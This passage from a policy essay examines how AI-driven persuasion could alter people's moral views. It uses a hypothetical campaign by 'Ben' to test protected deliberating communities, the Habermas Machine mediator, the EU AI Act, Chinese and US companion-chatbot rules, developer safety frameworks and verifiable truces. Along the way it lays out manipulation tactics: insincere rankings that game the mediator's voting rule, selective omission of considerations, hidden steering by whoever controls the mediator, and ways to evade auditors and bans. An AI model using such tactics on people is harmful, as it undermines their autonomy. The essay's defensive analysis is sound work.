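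A gradual reunion might be safer. A few members could meet Ben first while the others waited a year. If everyone who met him came back agreeing with him, the others would know to be careful, but they wouldn't know whether he had manipulated their friends or had been right.

### Losing the discipline of competition

A protected environment also shields people from the consequences of thinking badly, which is why Christiano finds decoupling scary as well as attractive. One of his examples is a man who isn't very careful and, given long enough, will build a misaligned AI or drive himself insane. Normally he would gradually lose influence to more effective people. If his resources don't depend on how well he thinks, he will keep all of them until something goes badly wrong.

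Christiano thought careful people could partly replace this discipline themselves. They could look for choices that would make them lose out in ordinary competition and think hard about whether they still endorsed those choices. Suppose Ann's community stopped listening to biologists. Outside the protected environment, it would make poor predictions about fish diseases and lose money. That would be a good reason to examine how the community had reached its moral views, though it wouldn't show that they were wrong.

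He feared that most people aren't careful enough to do this unless someone makes them. He suggested keeping some safer forms of competition, so that states might compete to be good places to live but not fight wars. Another option was to restrict people until they reached a reasonably high level of competence, though whoever set that level would have enormous power over the result.

Groups in Ann's community could compete at forecasting, or at finding flaws in each other's arguments. Competing for members would be riskier, because it would reward groups for being agreeable and sure of themselves, traits that also help bad ideas spread.

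People also argue partly to gain status, allies and better careers. If AI systems take over the competition for resources, this motive might weaken, and nobody knows what would replace it. People might argue more honestly, or they might lose interest in arguing well.

### Polls, assemblies and an AI mediator

Some small institutions already have a few of these protections. Participants in deliberative polls are chosen at random, so a campaign can't fill the room with its supporters. The polls used in DeliberationBench narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but that doesn't show that such polls can withstand attempts to mislead participants.

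Citizens' assemblies bring together small, representative groups of randomly selected people to discuss controversial issues. France, Canada and Iceland have used large-scale assemblies for major national decisions, and Ireland's assembly hears evidence from a wide range of experts. But *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports mixed evidence on whether assemblies make opinions more alike or more polarised, and whether they lead to better or worse decisions. Some participants may also adopt extreme positions strategically to gain influence.

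Their own study tested the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Groups of about five British participants discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the top statements. Participants ranked these and criticised the winner, then the system drafted revised versions and the group voted again. Each question took about 15 minutes.

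The whole study had 5,734 participants. To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. These mediators were trained and promised a generous bonus, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. In later experiments, 1,692 participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. Opinions within groups also moved closer together after AI mediation, which didn't happen when people only exchanged views.

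The private format offers some protection. Participants never talk to each other directly, so Ben's allies couldn't flatter or bully Ann. In surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. This is encouraging, but people often don't notice when something has influenced them.

But the system assumes that people state their opinions sincerely, as Tessler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge. To see how much this can matter, suppose seven people rank three statements: fish matter somewhat (*Some*), fish barely matter (*Little*), and fish matter as much as people (*Equal*).

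| Members | Sincere ranking | Ranking when Ben's allies are insincere |
|---|---|---|
| 2 undecided people | Some, Little, Equal | Some, Little, Equal |
| 3 allies of Ben | Little, Some, Equal | Little, Equal, Some |
| 2 allies of Clara | Equal, Some, Little | Equal, Some, Little |

If everyone is sincere, *Some* wins, beating *Little* by 4 votes to 3 and *Equal* by 5 to 2. If Ben's allies pretend to like *Some* least, it still beats *Little* by 4 to 3 but loses to *Equal* by 5 to 2. *Little* beats *Equal* by 5 to 2, so the results form a circle. The Schulze method, a ranked voting rule that the Habermas Machine can use, resolves this by ignoring the narrowest result, the victory of *Some* over *Little*. *Little*, Ben's preferred statement, then wins, although four of the seven people prefer *Some* to it.

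Ben's allies could try this by writing opinions that led the AI to predict the false rankings, and then voting the same way. They might also gain influence by writing many critiques. The system weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion at first, but tended to give minority views too much weight after processing the critiques.

Whoever controls the mediator could influence the result even more easily. If it drafted 32 statements and the group would accept ten of them, they could have it always pick the one closest to Ben's view. Participants would see a statement they liked and never learn about the other nine. The researchers found no sign that biases in the AI caused the shifts in opinion, but they hadn't told the AI to favour a side. *Agora* (2026) notes a related concern that using language models to summarise public input could concentrate too much power over how that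 input is interpreted.

Later work has mostly tried to include more people or questioned what the system is for. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would look for agreement at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. Members could inspect the statements at every level, which would make it harder to insert a conclusion unnoticed higher up. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That could save Ann a lot of time, but she wants to find out what she would conclude if she thought it through, and her representative can only start from what she thinks now.

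*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection from Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself didn't argue for structuring deliberation to produce consensus. This matters for moral questions because the statement most people can accept may have little content, such as "animals deserve respect". *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) concludes that certain groups may be significantly less willing to accept an AI mediator.

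None of these studies shows that a group can resist deliberate manipulation. Tessler and colleagues call for red teaming, in which researchers try to break a system, and they don't know whether participants would act in good faith if the political stakes were real. Researchers could test a group's resistance fairly cheaply by secretly paying one or two members of each group to push for a particular conclusion, then checking which rules made them less successful.

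### A community for Ann, and how Ben would attack it

Suppose 500 people join Ann in a protected community for ten years. Organisers choose them at random from everyone who controls a share of the future and hasn't decided how much animals matter, then divide them into five groups. The table shows the main rules and how Ben might get around each.

| Rule | Ben's attack |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can address members only through a shared archive, which gives every organisation equal space. | Found twenty organisations and claim space for each. |
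| Each group consults three AI advisers from different developers. | Fill the internet with his arguments before the developers train the advisers. |
| Groups hear Ben and Clara in different orders and have no contact with each other for five years. | Find an argument that works on everyone, whatever the order. |
| Anyone may leave, but nobody can commit their share until the ten years are over. | Befriend the people who leave, and wait. |
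| Organisers plant flawed arguments and publish how many members catch. | Use valid arguments that rest on a bad moral premise. |
| The period ends after ten years unless two thirds of members vote to extend it. | Save his most persuasive material for the last few weeks. |

Tracing who funds each organisation would expose some of the twenty, and the community could then divide the space between sides. To defend against a late campaign, it could close the archive at the end of the ten years and wait ten months before voting. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of AI's effect on policy attitudes had faded after about ten months. The delay would help Ann's community if moral persuasion fades in the same way and Ben can't reach members while they wait.

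The rule about extensions is a response to Hanson's fear of a regime in which a small group could block any attempt to end the debate. Under this rule, a third of the members can refuse to continue it. A contented majority could still renew the arrangement every decade, so the founders might also set a final date that nobody can change. That would itself be a binding commitment, and Ben might benefit if the date arrived just as the members were beginning to see what was wrong with his argument.

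Ben could do more damage before the community opens. Choosing members by lot stops him from filling it with his allies, but if he has spent years influencing the public, a random sample will include many people he has influenced. Organisers could look for members who had used different AI systems, or very little AI, and compare their views, but they would have trouble separating Ben's influence from the other ways these people differ.

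He could also keep building while the members think, because the ban on irrevocable commitments applies only to them. If he covers every suitable coastline with fish farms during those ten years, their conclusion may no longer make much practical difference. Their AI systems could try to keep some coastline free, but Ben would accuse the community, with some justification, of taking Clara's side before it had finished deliberating.

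The rules would also do nothing about a member who has come to agree with Ben and argues for his view sincerely and well. She may have been persuaded by a good argument, or by a manipulative one she heard years before she joined. The community has no good reason to silence her in either case. It can only make sure other members have time to answer her before anyone acts on what she says.

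## What do existing laws and company rules forbid?

Ann's community can bind only its members, but a law could bind Ben without his agreement. The European Union has the broadest rule, a ban on AI systems that manipulate people. China, some American states and some AI developers have narrower rules. Most of these rules wouldn't forbid Ben's campaign, because they protect people's health, money and safety, and it's hard to show that a changed moral view damages any of these.

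### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists practices that nobody may engage in. artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the wording of Article 5(1)(a), which bans selling or using an AI system that manipulates people in a harmful way. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, four conditions must all hold:

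1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These aim to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

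Ben might not meet the first condition, because the Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. If he contacts Ann only because he thinks she is making a moral mistake, he may be exempt, though the company that supplied his AI isn't. He would probably lose the exemption if he were promoting a fish-farming business.

Ben's AI may well have used a forbidden technique. The Commission notes that European judges have treated even accurate information as misleading when its presentation distorts a decision. One of its examples of a subliminal technique is misdirection, or drawing attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. Ben's AI did roughly this when it told Ann six considerations about animals and left out four. But the ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as giving relevant and accurate information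 and being open about the AI system's objectives. Ben's AI would have a good defence if it had introduced itself as his advocate, but a poor one if it had posed as a neutral guide.

The third condition is harder to judge. The Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the relevant information, and Ann was missing four of the ten considerations. Ben could reply that her ability to decide was intact, since she could have asked her own assistant for the rest. He could add that she might have agreed with him after hearing all ten. Authorities would normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react, but they can look at the particular person when the manipulation is personalised.

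The Act requires a decision, so a change of opinion isn't enough by itself. The Commission does, however, count interference with how people form opinions and beliefs. Ann makes a decision when she tells her AI what to do with her share of the future. The authorities could act before then, because a likely effect is enough.

### Whether a changed value counts as harm

The case against Ben probably fails at the fourth condition. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, sometimes compounded by wider harm to society. Ann is healthy, solvent and content with her new view. The animals may suffer terribly, but the Act protects persons. Harm to a fish could count only as damage to somebody's property, which the Commission treats as physical harm, but Ben would own the fish.

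The change in Ann's values might not count as significant harm in itself. The case for counting it is that the ban exists to protect people's autonomy, and the Commission says that long-lasting or irreversible harm typically counts as significant, which would fit a locked-in moral view well. But the third condition already covers damage to a person's ability to decide freely, so the fourth would add almost nothing if the same damage also counted as significant harm. The Commission also wants authorities to judge severity by objective and observable effects, and the main observable effect on Ann is that she holds an opinion many people reach without manipulation.

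The table applies the Commission's guidelines to several versions of Ben's campaign.

| What Ben's AI does | Forbidden technique? | Significant harm to a person? | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Ann the six considerations as Ben's declared advocate | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Gives her the same six while posing as a neutral guide | Arguably | Probably not | Probably not |
| Shows her images too briefly to notice, so that fish come to disgust her | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
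| Makes her emotionally dependent on it until her mental health collapses | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Deceives her about an ethnic minority and incites her to attack its members | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hidden images would probably be legal. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, and considers it lawful because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. Nearly everyone agrees that smoking is harmful, but people disagree about the moral status of fish, so an authority would have to take a side before it could call Ann's new view a harm.

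The ban applies more strongly when a moral question is about people. If Ben deceived Ann into believing that some group of humans had no moral worth, and she was likely to injure them as a result, the harm to them would count under the ban.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The ban doesn't require a manipulative technique or an impaired ability to make informed decisions. In one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot plays on migrants' discontent to push them towards extremist views, including violence. The Commission also mentions that exploitative AI could shape children's values and beliefs. But this ban again requires significant harm, and the listed vulnerabilities don't cover loneliness or being undecided about morality.

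The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the bans can also apply when nobody meant to manipulate anyone. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from human feedback, which is one way Ann's assistant might go wrong. But if the behaviour is incidental, a provider can defend itself by showing that it took appropriate precautions.

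### Penalties and enforcement

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission concludes that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, which makes a broad reading of "harm" less likely.

The guidelines themselves aren't binding. The European Commission approved a draft in February 2025, to apply once it had formally adopted them. A later listing of the text gives the date 29 July 2025, but Carette (2026) wrote in *Boundaries Of AI* in January that formal approval was still pending.

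The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions new tools for complaints and whistleblowers. There seem to be no publicly reported cases under the manipulation bans yet, so it is unclear how strictly authorities will apply them.

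Legislators extended Article 5 in 2026, but the new bans don't concern manipulation. Since 2 December it has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider can break the new rules if such output is reasonably foreseeable and its safeguards are inadequate. A regulator can test an image generator for this by looking at its images, but reading an argument wouldn't show whether it misleads by omission.

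Since August 2026, another set of rules has required chatbots to identify themselves as automated and deepfakes to carry a label. This probably won't help Ann much, since such labels do little to make people harder to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing a chatbot's aim and instructions worked better, but the new rules don't require that.

### Rules on companions and political advertising

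China's rules come closer to covering the slow kind of influence that could change someone's values. Its measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's personality and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through them article by article. Providers may not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm the users' legitimate rights and interests. They also may not pander excessively to users, make them emotionally dependent, or design a service to control their psychology. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must remind users how long they have been talking.

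If Ben's AI spent a year becoming Ann's closest friend and then used her affection to change her mind about animals, the provider might be breaking these rules. But the rules protect users' own interests, so, like the European ban, they don't easily cover harm to animals. They also leave out question-and-answer services, work assistants and educational services, which people might well use for help with moral questions. Providers who refuse to correct a violation risk fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if they have endangered people's life and health. The maximum European fine is more than a thousand times larger.

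The measures also prohibit AI companions from generating content that violates "socialist core values" and require their training data to comply with those values. The same law therefore limits private manipulation and promotes the state's own moral outlook, so it would offer little reassurance to someone whose reflection led them to reject that outlook.

American states have concentrated on suicide, children and users who mistake a chatbot for a person. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. They must remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours that the chatbot is AI, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content for them. People injured by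 a violation can sue. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires safeguards against self-harm and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. Neither law forbids a companion to argue one-sidedly for a moral view.

The EU's regulation on political advertising allows online political advertisers to target people only with personal data that those people supplied themselves, and only with their explicit consent. Advertisers can't build profiles from sensitive data, which in EU law includes religious and philosophical beliefs. They must also disclose that a message is a political advertisement and explain how they targeted it, including any use of AI.

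These rules would fit Ann's problem fairly well, because Ben's AI chose its considerations according to what would move her. The rules limit such selection without requiring anyone to judge whether an argument is good. But they cover only messages connected with political actors, elections or legislation, and Ben is trying to change what one person does with her own resources. They might apply if he were campaigning for a law on fish farming. Even then, they might not stop him if Ann consented to targeting or if he sent the same six considerations to everyone.

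### How far free speech allows the law to go

Legislators could try to close the gap by declaring that a manipulated change of values is a harm in itself. In the United States, the First Amendment would make such a law very hard to defend. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted drug companies from buying records of what individual doctors prescribed and using them to tailor sales pitches. The Court reasoned that a state can't burden speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. Ben's tailored argument about animals is less commercial than a sales pitch, so it would probably get even stronger protection.

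He wouldn't necessarily lose that protection by lying, either. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court overturned a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military honours. American states can punish fraud and defamation, but they have no general power to punish falsehood, let alone true statements that leave something out.

It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's chatbot output was speech, though the lawsuit was still at an early stage. This could make it easier to restrict a companion chatbot that manipulates someone on nobody's behalf. It would probably help less against Ben, who could argue that he is the speaker and the AI is only his tool.

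European law leaves more room for restrictions. Swiss broadcasters refused to show an advertisement against the industrial farming of pigs because it was political. In *VgT Verein gegen Tierfabriken v. Switzerland* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights found that the refusal violated the campaigners' freedom of expression. But in *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the court voted nine to eight to uphold a British ban on political advertising on television and radio, which had kept an animal rights group off the air. The British government had argued that without a ban, rich groups could buy so much airtime that they would distort public debate.

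That reasoning could support a neutral limit on how many messages one person's AI may send, since it would restrain Ben and Clara equally. It gives much less support to a rule against changing people's minds about animals, because officials would have to decide which changes were improper.

### Freedom of thought

Some lawyers argue that human rights law already protects people like Ann. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may restrict how people act on their beliefs, but not what they think. These lawyers argue that the right would be worth little if it stopped governments from punishing thoughts but let anyone with a powerful AI alter them. In 2021, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, listed protection from having one's thoughts impermissibly altered among the right's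 proposed elements.

Much depends on how "impermissible" is defined, and the philosophical disputes about manipulation show how hard that is. European judges have had to attempt a definition because Greece has a law against proselytism. It forbids attempts to undermine someone's religious beliefs by fraud or inducements, or by taking advantage of their inexperience, trust, need or naivety. Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, was convicted under this law after he talked about religion with the wife of a local Orthodox cantor in her home.

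In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had violated Minos Kokkinakis's freedom of religion by convicting him of proselytism. The Court accepted that a state may punish improper proselytism, such as putting pressure on people in distress, but found that the Greek courts hadn't shown that he had done anything improper.

Under the judgment, a European state may apparently protect people's deepest convictions from abusive persuasion, even if they lose no money and suffer no injury. But the authorities had used that power against a member of an unpopular minority who was talking to a neighbour about God. A law against manipulating moral views could similarly be used against anyone who challenges the majority's treatment of animals.

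The Commission grounds the AI Act's ban mainly in human dignity, which it takes to include individual autonomy, and not in freedom of thought. A court could still use freedom of thought to interpret the ban more broadly, but it would have to go against the Commission's advice to read it narrowly.

### Developers' danger thresholds

Some AI developers have promised to take precautions when their models develop dangerous capabilities, but they disagree about whether persuasion is one of them. Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

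Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, still lists manipulation as one of three kinds of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google tests a new frontier model before its first external release and sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level. Reaching the threshold triggers a closer assessment and a response plan. Version 3.1 also added a lower tier for significant but less severe risks, though not yet for manipulation.

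To test for manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) measures people's attitudes and then randomly assigns them to "explicit steering" by AI, "non-explicit steering" by AI, or a comparison group without AI. It then measures their attitudes again and observes what they do. It studies both how well manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it. Measuring behaviour as well as opinions is better than measuring opinions alone, though a person's opinions and behaviour can both change without any change in their underlying values.

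Google still calls the manipulation level exploratory and decides for itself whether a model has reached that level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Google may also consider rival models. If they are equally capable and have few safeguards, it regards the extra risk from releasing its own model as probably low. If companies were competing to build more persuasive models, this would weaken the precautions just as persuasive AI became common.

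Persuasion was one of four risks in the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. In one of OpenAI's tests, models wrote replies to posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and human evaluators compared these with replies written by people. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o and o1 were more persuasive than roughly 80 to 90% of the human writers. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the framework and said it would instead address it through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

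OpenAI's revised framework was meant for severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Persuading a population to stop caring about animals would meet neither test, however bad the change was. Ben's campaign does not count as harmful under the AI Act for much the same reason.

Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it thought the ability wasn't yet well enough understood. In April 2024, it had published a test in which people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus were about as persuasive as those written by humans. In later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, newer models beat expert persuaders in live conversation,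 which suggests the earlier result is out of date.

European law now requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to address harmful manipulation, among other risks of large-scale harm, Help Net Security reports. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate these providers, order corrective measures and fine them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories of the voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show compliance. Meta didn't sign, but the legal duties still apply to it.

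This duty concerns large-scale harm, so it probably wouldn't cover a single campaign aimed at Ann. A model that could do the same to millions of people should at least attract a regulator's attention. The regulator would then have to explain why this was harmful even though people had sincerely changed their minds about fish.

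## Could rival parties agree not to work on each other's values?

Ben and Clara could promise each other not to use certain means to change someone's mind about fish, and agree on what happens to anyone who breaks the promise. They wouldn't need a regulator to decide whether changing someone's mind about fish is a harm. States with powerful AI and the companies that build it could do the same. Paul Christiano suggested that rivals might agree not to race ahead of one another or use some kinds of manipulation, or that a society might divide into communities with their own agreements of this sort. He thought they might want to do this fairly early if people began to suspect someone of manipulating the social contract to gain power.

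Wei Dai replied that in a sane civilisation, many people would already be studying how to write and enforce such agreements, including how to define the manipulation they forbid. As far as he could tell, almost nobody was. He thought that if this work succeeded, metaphilosophy might not even need to be solved to prevent huge losses from bad deliberation. No such agreement between holders of powerful AI seems to exist yet, but election candidates and hostile states have tried to limit persuasion in other ways.

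### When a promise would hold

In the persuasion game, Ben would gain 1 by breaking a promise to refrain, whatever Clara did. If Clara detects a breach with probability *d*, and Ben then receives a penalty *P*, he does better to keep his promise when *d* × *P* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 5, he does better to keep it if she detects more than 20% of breaches.

False accusations make this harder. If Ben would be penalized with probability *f* even when he had kept his promise, the condition becomes (*d* − *f*) × *P* > 1. Suppose Clara catches 30% of breaches but would also falsely accuse Ben 15% of the time if he kept his promise. With a penalty of 5, cheating raises his expected penalty by only 0.75, which is less than 1, so he cheats.

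A larger penalty would help, but somebody has to impose it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses equipping AI chips with hardware that could show other states how the chips' owners use them. In the simplest version, the hardware wouldn't impose penalties, and states would comply because they expected the others to retaliate, probably by dropping the rules themselves. If Clara retaliates by returning to persuasion, Ben gets 2 per round instead of 3, so she would need five rounds to impose a penalty of 5. Clara would also lose 5 over those rounds, so she may well prefer to forgive Ben after the first round.

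If a single irrevocable instruction from Ann would be worth 20 to Ben, a penalty of 5 won't deter him even if Clara is certain to catch him. He could instead leave a deposit worth more than he could win, but he and Clara would have to find someone they both trusted to hold it.

### A truce between two candidates

In 2012, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren, rivals for a Senate seat in Massachusetts, wanted to keep outside groups from advertising in their race. The Supreme Court had struck down limits on such spending by corporations in *Citizens United* (2010), so the candidates made a private contract, the People's Pledge. If an outside group ran a broadcast or online ad that helped one candidate, that candidate's campaign had to give half the ad's cost to a charity of the opponent's choice. Sitaraman (2014) explains why the pledge held in *Contracting Around Citizens United*. He worked for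 Warren while her campaign was drafting the pledge, so he isn't a neutral source.

Two groups broke the terms that March, apparently without knowing about them. Brown's campaign agreed to pay $327 for the first breach and almost $35,000 for the second, and no other group bought advertisements of the kind the pledge covered. Common Cause, an advocacy group that supports such pledges, calculated that outside groups accounted for 9% of spending in the race, compared with an average of 57% in similar races. Those races may have differed in other ways, but even the lowest of the three comparison figures reported by the Valley Advocate was 47%, in Ohio.

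No court enforced the pledge. Sitaraman thinks outside groups stayed away mainly because candidates can spend their own money more effectively than outsiders, who don't know the campaign's plans. If so, the fine alone makes an advertisement counterproductive only when a dollar of outside spending is worth less than 50 cents of the candidate's own. Much of the remaining pressure to comply came from publicity, because a candidate who refused to pay would have broken a public promise a few months after making it, in front of reporters and an opponent eager to point it out.

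Ben and Clara could copy the pledge's rule that each candidate had to pay when groups they didn't control helped them. If Ben had to pay whenever anyone's AI manipulated people towards his view, he would gain less from using front organisations and would have a reason to restrain his allies. But Clara could then run a crude campaign for his view to make him pay. Sitaraman calls the electoral version of this "sham advertising". The pledge did little about it beyond committing the candidates to address it if it arose.

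The pledge didn't cover recorded phone calls, and Crossroads GPS, a group linked to the Republican strategist Karl Rove, paid for some about Warren. Public Citizen points out that the pledge also left out direct mail and canvassing. When two other candidates renewed it in 2013, they added direct mail but still omitted recorded calls, according to Common Cause's *Citizens United Snubbed by Renewed Peoples Pledge*. The Brown–Warren race cost $77 million, more than any earlier Senate race, so the pledge may have changed who tried to persuade voters more than how much persuasion they heard.

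Many candidates have refused such offers, including in Los Angeles and New Jersey. Sitaraman thinks rivals are most likely to sign when each fears the other will get more outside help. Brown expected attacks from liberal groups, and Warren expected them from Wall Street. Both also had something to gain immediately. Strategists cited in Roll Call's *Massachusetts Senate Victor Likely to Claim Edge From Peoples Pledge* (2012) thought the truce stopped ads that were hurting Brown, and one thought it gave Warren time to introduce herself to voters. Sitaraman's view supports Christiano's advice to agree early, before Ben and Clara know whose AI is the better persuader.

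### Truces between states

South Korea turned off the propaganda loudspeakers on its border with North Korea in June 2025, and the North appeared to stop its own in return (Sobhan, 2025, *South Korea halts propaganda broadcasts along border*). Each side can check this kind of truce by listening. Even so, residents of the border city of Paju reported hearing northern broadcasts in late October 2026, but South Korea's intelligence service dismissed the reports as false. The northern speakers were still silent at the start of November, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea's loudspeakers remain silent despite Kim Yo-jong's October warning* (2026).

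Quarrels about other things have been the greater danger to these truces. After an earlier halt agreed in August 2015, the South switched its speakers back on the following January in response to a nuclear test. Korea JoongAng Daily's *The North vowed to resume its loudspeaker broadcasts* (2026) traces the North's latest threat to a border dispute in which southern troops fired warning shots at northern soldiers. Ben and Clara will also compete for money and land, and either might abandon a truce on persuasion to punish the other for something else.

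Formal treaties have a worse record. The League of Nations' *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1936) restricted hostile propaganda and false news and came into force in April 1938. But Italy had withdrawn from the conference that drew it up, Hungary withheld its signature, and the Soviet Union signed only with reservations, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936). In May 1938 a British minister told Parliament that the Soviet government still hadn't ratified it (Hansard, 1938). The convention therefore didn't bind some of the states whose broadcasts worried their neighbours most.

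Britain obtained a separate promise about propaganda from Italy in April 1938. By June 1939, one member of Parliament was complaining that Italy had broken it (Hansard, 1939). Another alleged that the Italian station at Bari had reported an entirely fictitious rising in Transjordan. The government was following the broadcasts but hadn't thought it desirable to protest about any recent ones (Hansard, 1939). Britain could detect almost every breach, but the expected penalty, *d* × *P*, is zero if breaches go unpunished.

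### Catching Ben

Ben's AI can try to change Ann's values in private, and each message may look like ordinary conversation about ethics. Suppose that if Ben is cheating, 1% of his AI's conversations are manipulative. Auditors read 200 of its conversations, chosen at random. They recognise one manipulative conversation in ten and wrongly flag one innocent conversation in 200. They will then flag at least one conversation about 70% of the time if Ben is cheating and 63% of the time if he isn't. If one flag triggers a penalty of 5, cheating raises his expected penalty by only about 0.3, far less than the 1 he gains.

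A larger sample would help. Out of 100,000 conversations, auditors would flag about 595 if Ben were cheating and 500 if he weren't, a difference much too large to be due to chance. AI could read them all. But Ann and thousands of others would have to let strangers inspect their private conversations about morality, and Clara would need to know how often auditors flag honest conversations by mistake. Ben could always claim that his were flagged more often because they were unusually heated.

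Inspectors could look at the machines instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check each other's compliance with rules on AI. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices that would intercept data passing between chips or measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Many of the technical methods don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. Baker and colleagues also warn that inspections could leak secrets and concentrate power.

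Their methods are mainly for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. A persuader may need far less. The AI systems that beat champion debaters were general-purpose models instructed to persuade, and adapting an existing model takes much less computing than building one. Baker and colleagues note that testing a company's public products would miss private uses, including disinformation farms, and that a dishonest developer might recognise a test and fake the results. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they are less likely to expose Ben if he needs only three colleagues and can choose loyal ones.

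These checks also require a rule that inspectors can state in terms of measurable properties of AI models, data or code. A ban on training AI on before-and-after measurements of people's moral views comes much closer to this than a ban on manipulation, which fails because philosophers can't agree on what it forbids.

### Five things they could ban

| Ban | How to check it | How Ben could evade it |
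|---|---|---|
| Training AI on measured changes in people's values | Inspect training data and code, and protect whistleblowers | Train on something related, such as donations, or keep the training run small |
| Keeping private models of individual targets | Audit stored data and let people see their own files | Offer Ann a free assistant that gets to know her |
| Hiding that a speaker is an AI | Send decoy targets and investigate suspicious accounts | Pay people to send what the AI writes |
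| Contacting people more than an agreed amount | Count messages | Spread the messages among many organisations |
| Using AI for any moral advocacy | Ask the AI to argue for moral positions | Present moral arguments as factual ones |

The training ban would remove an attacker's ability to improve by trial and error, one of the main advantages Dai identified. It wouldn't undo the persuasive ability general-purpose models already have, but it could keep specialised systems from becoming much more persuasive. Researchers would need permission to measure how AI changes people's values, or nobody could study the danger. Only a few companies train the strongest models, so they could agree to this ban among themselves, but anyone could still adapt an open-weight model in secret.

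Rivals might agree more easily to ban private models of targets, because tailoring messages to individuals has added little in experiments so far, and rivals readily give up tools that hardly work. Bans on subliminal advertising may cause so little trouble partly for the same reason, since there is little evidence that it sells much. A ban on private models would become more useful, and harder to keep, if AI learned to use years of personal data well. It would also need an exception for Ann's own assistant, which can protect her better if it knows her history.

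Telling people that they are talking to an AI barely reduces its influence, but it would let Ann's assistant count how often AI systems contact her, which a limit on contact would require. The limit would have to cover Ben's total contact with people, not just the speed of each conversation. Even the slowed-down AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments moved people by nearly 10 percentage points, and Ben could run a million slow conversations at once. Participants also rated the slowed AI as more human-like, by 7.5 points out of 100, so slowing AI down without requiring it to identify itself could make it easier to pass off as a person.

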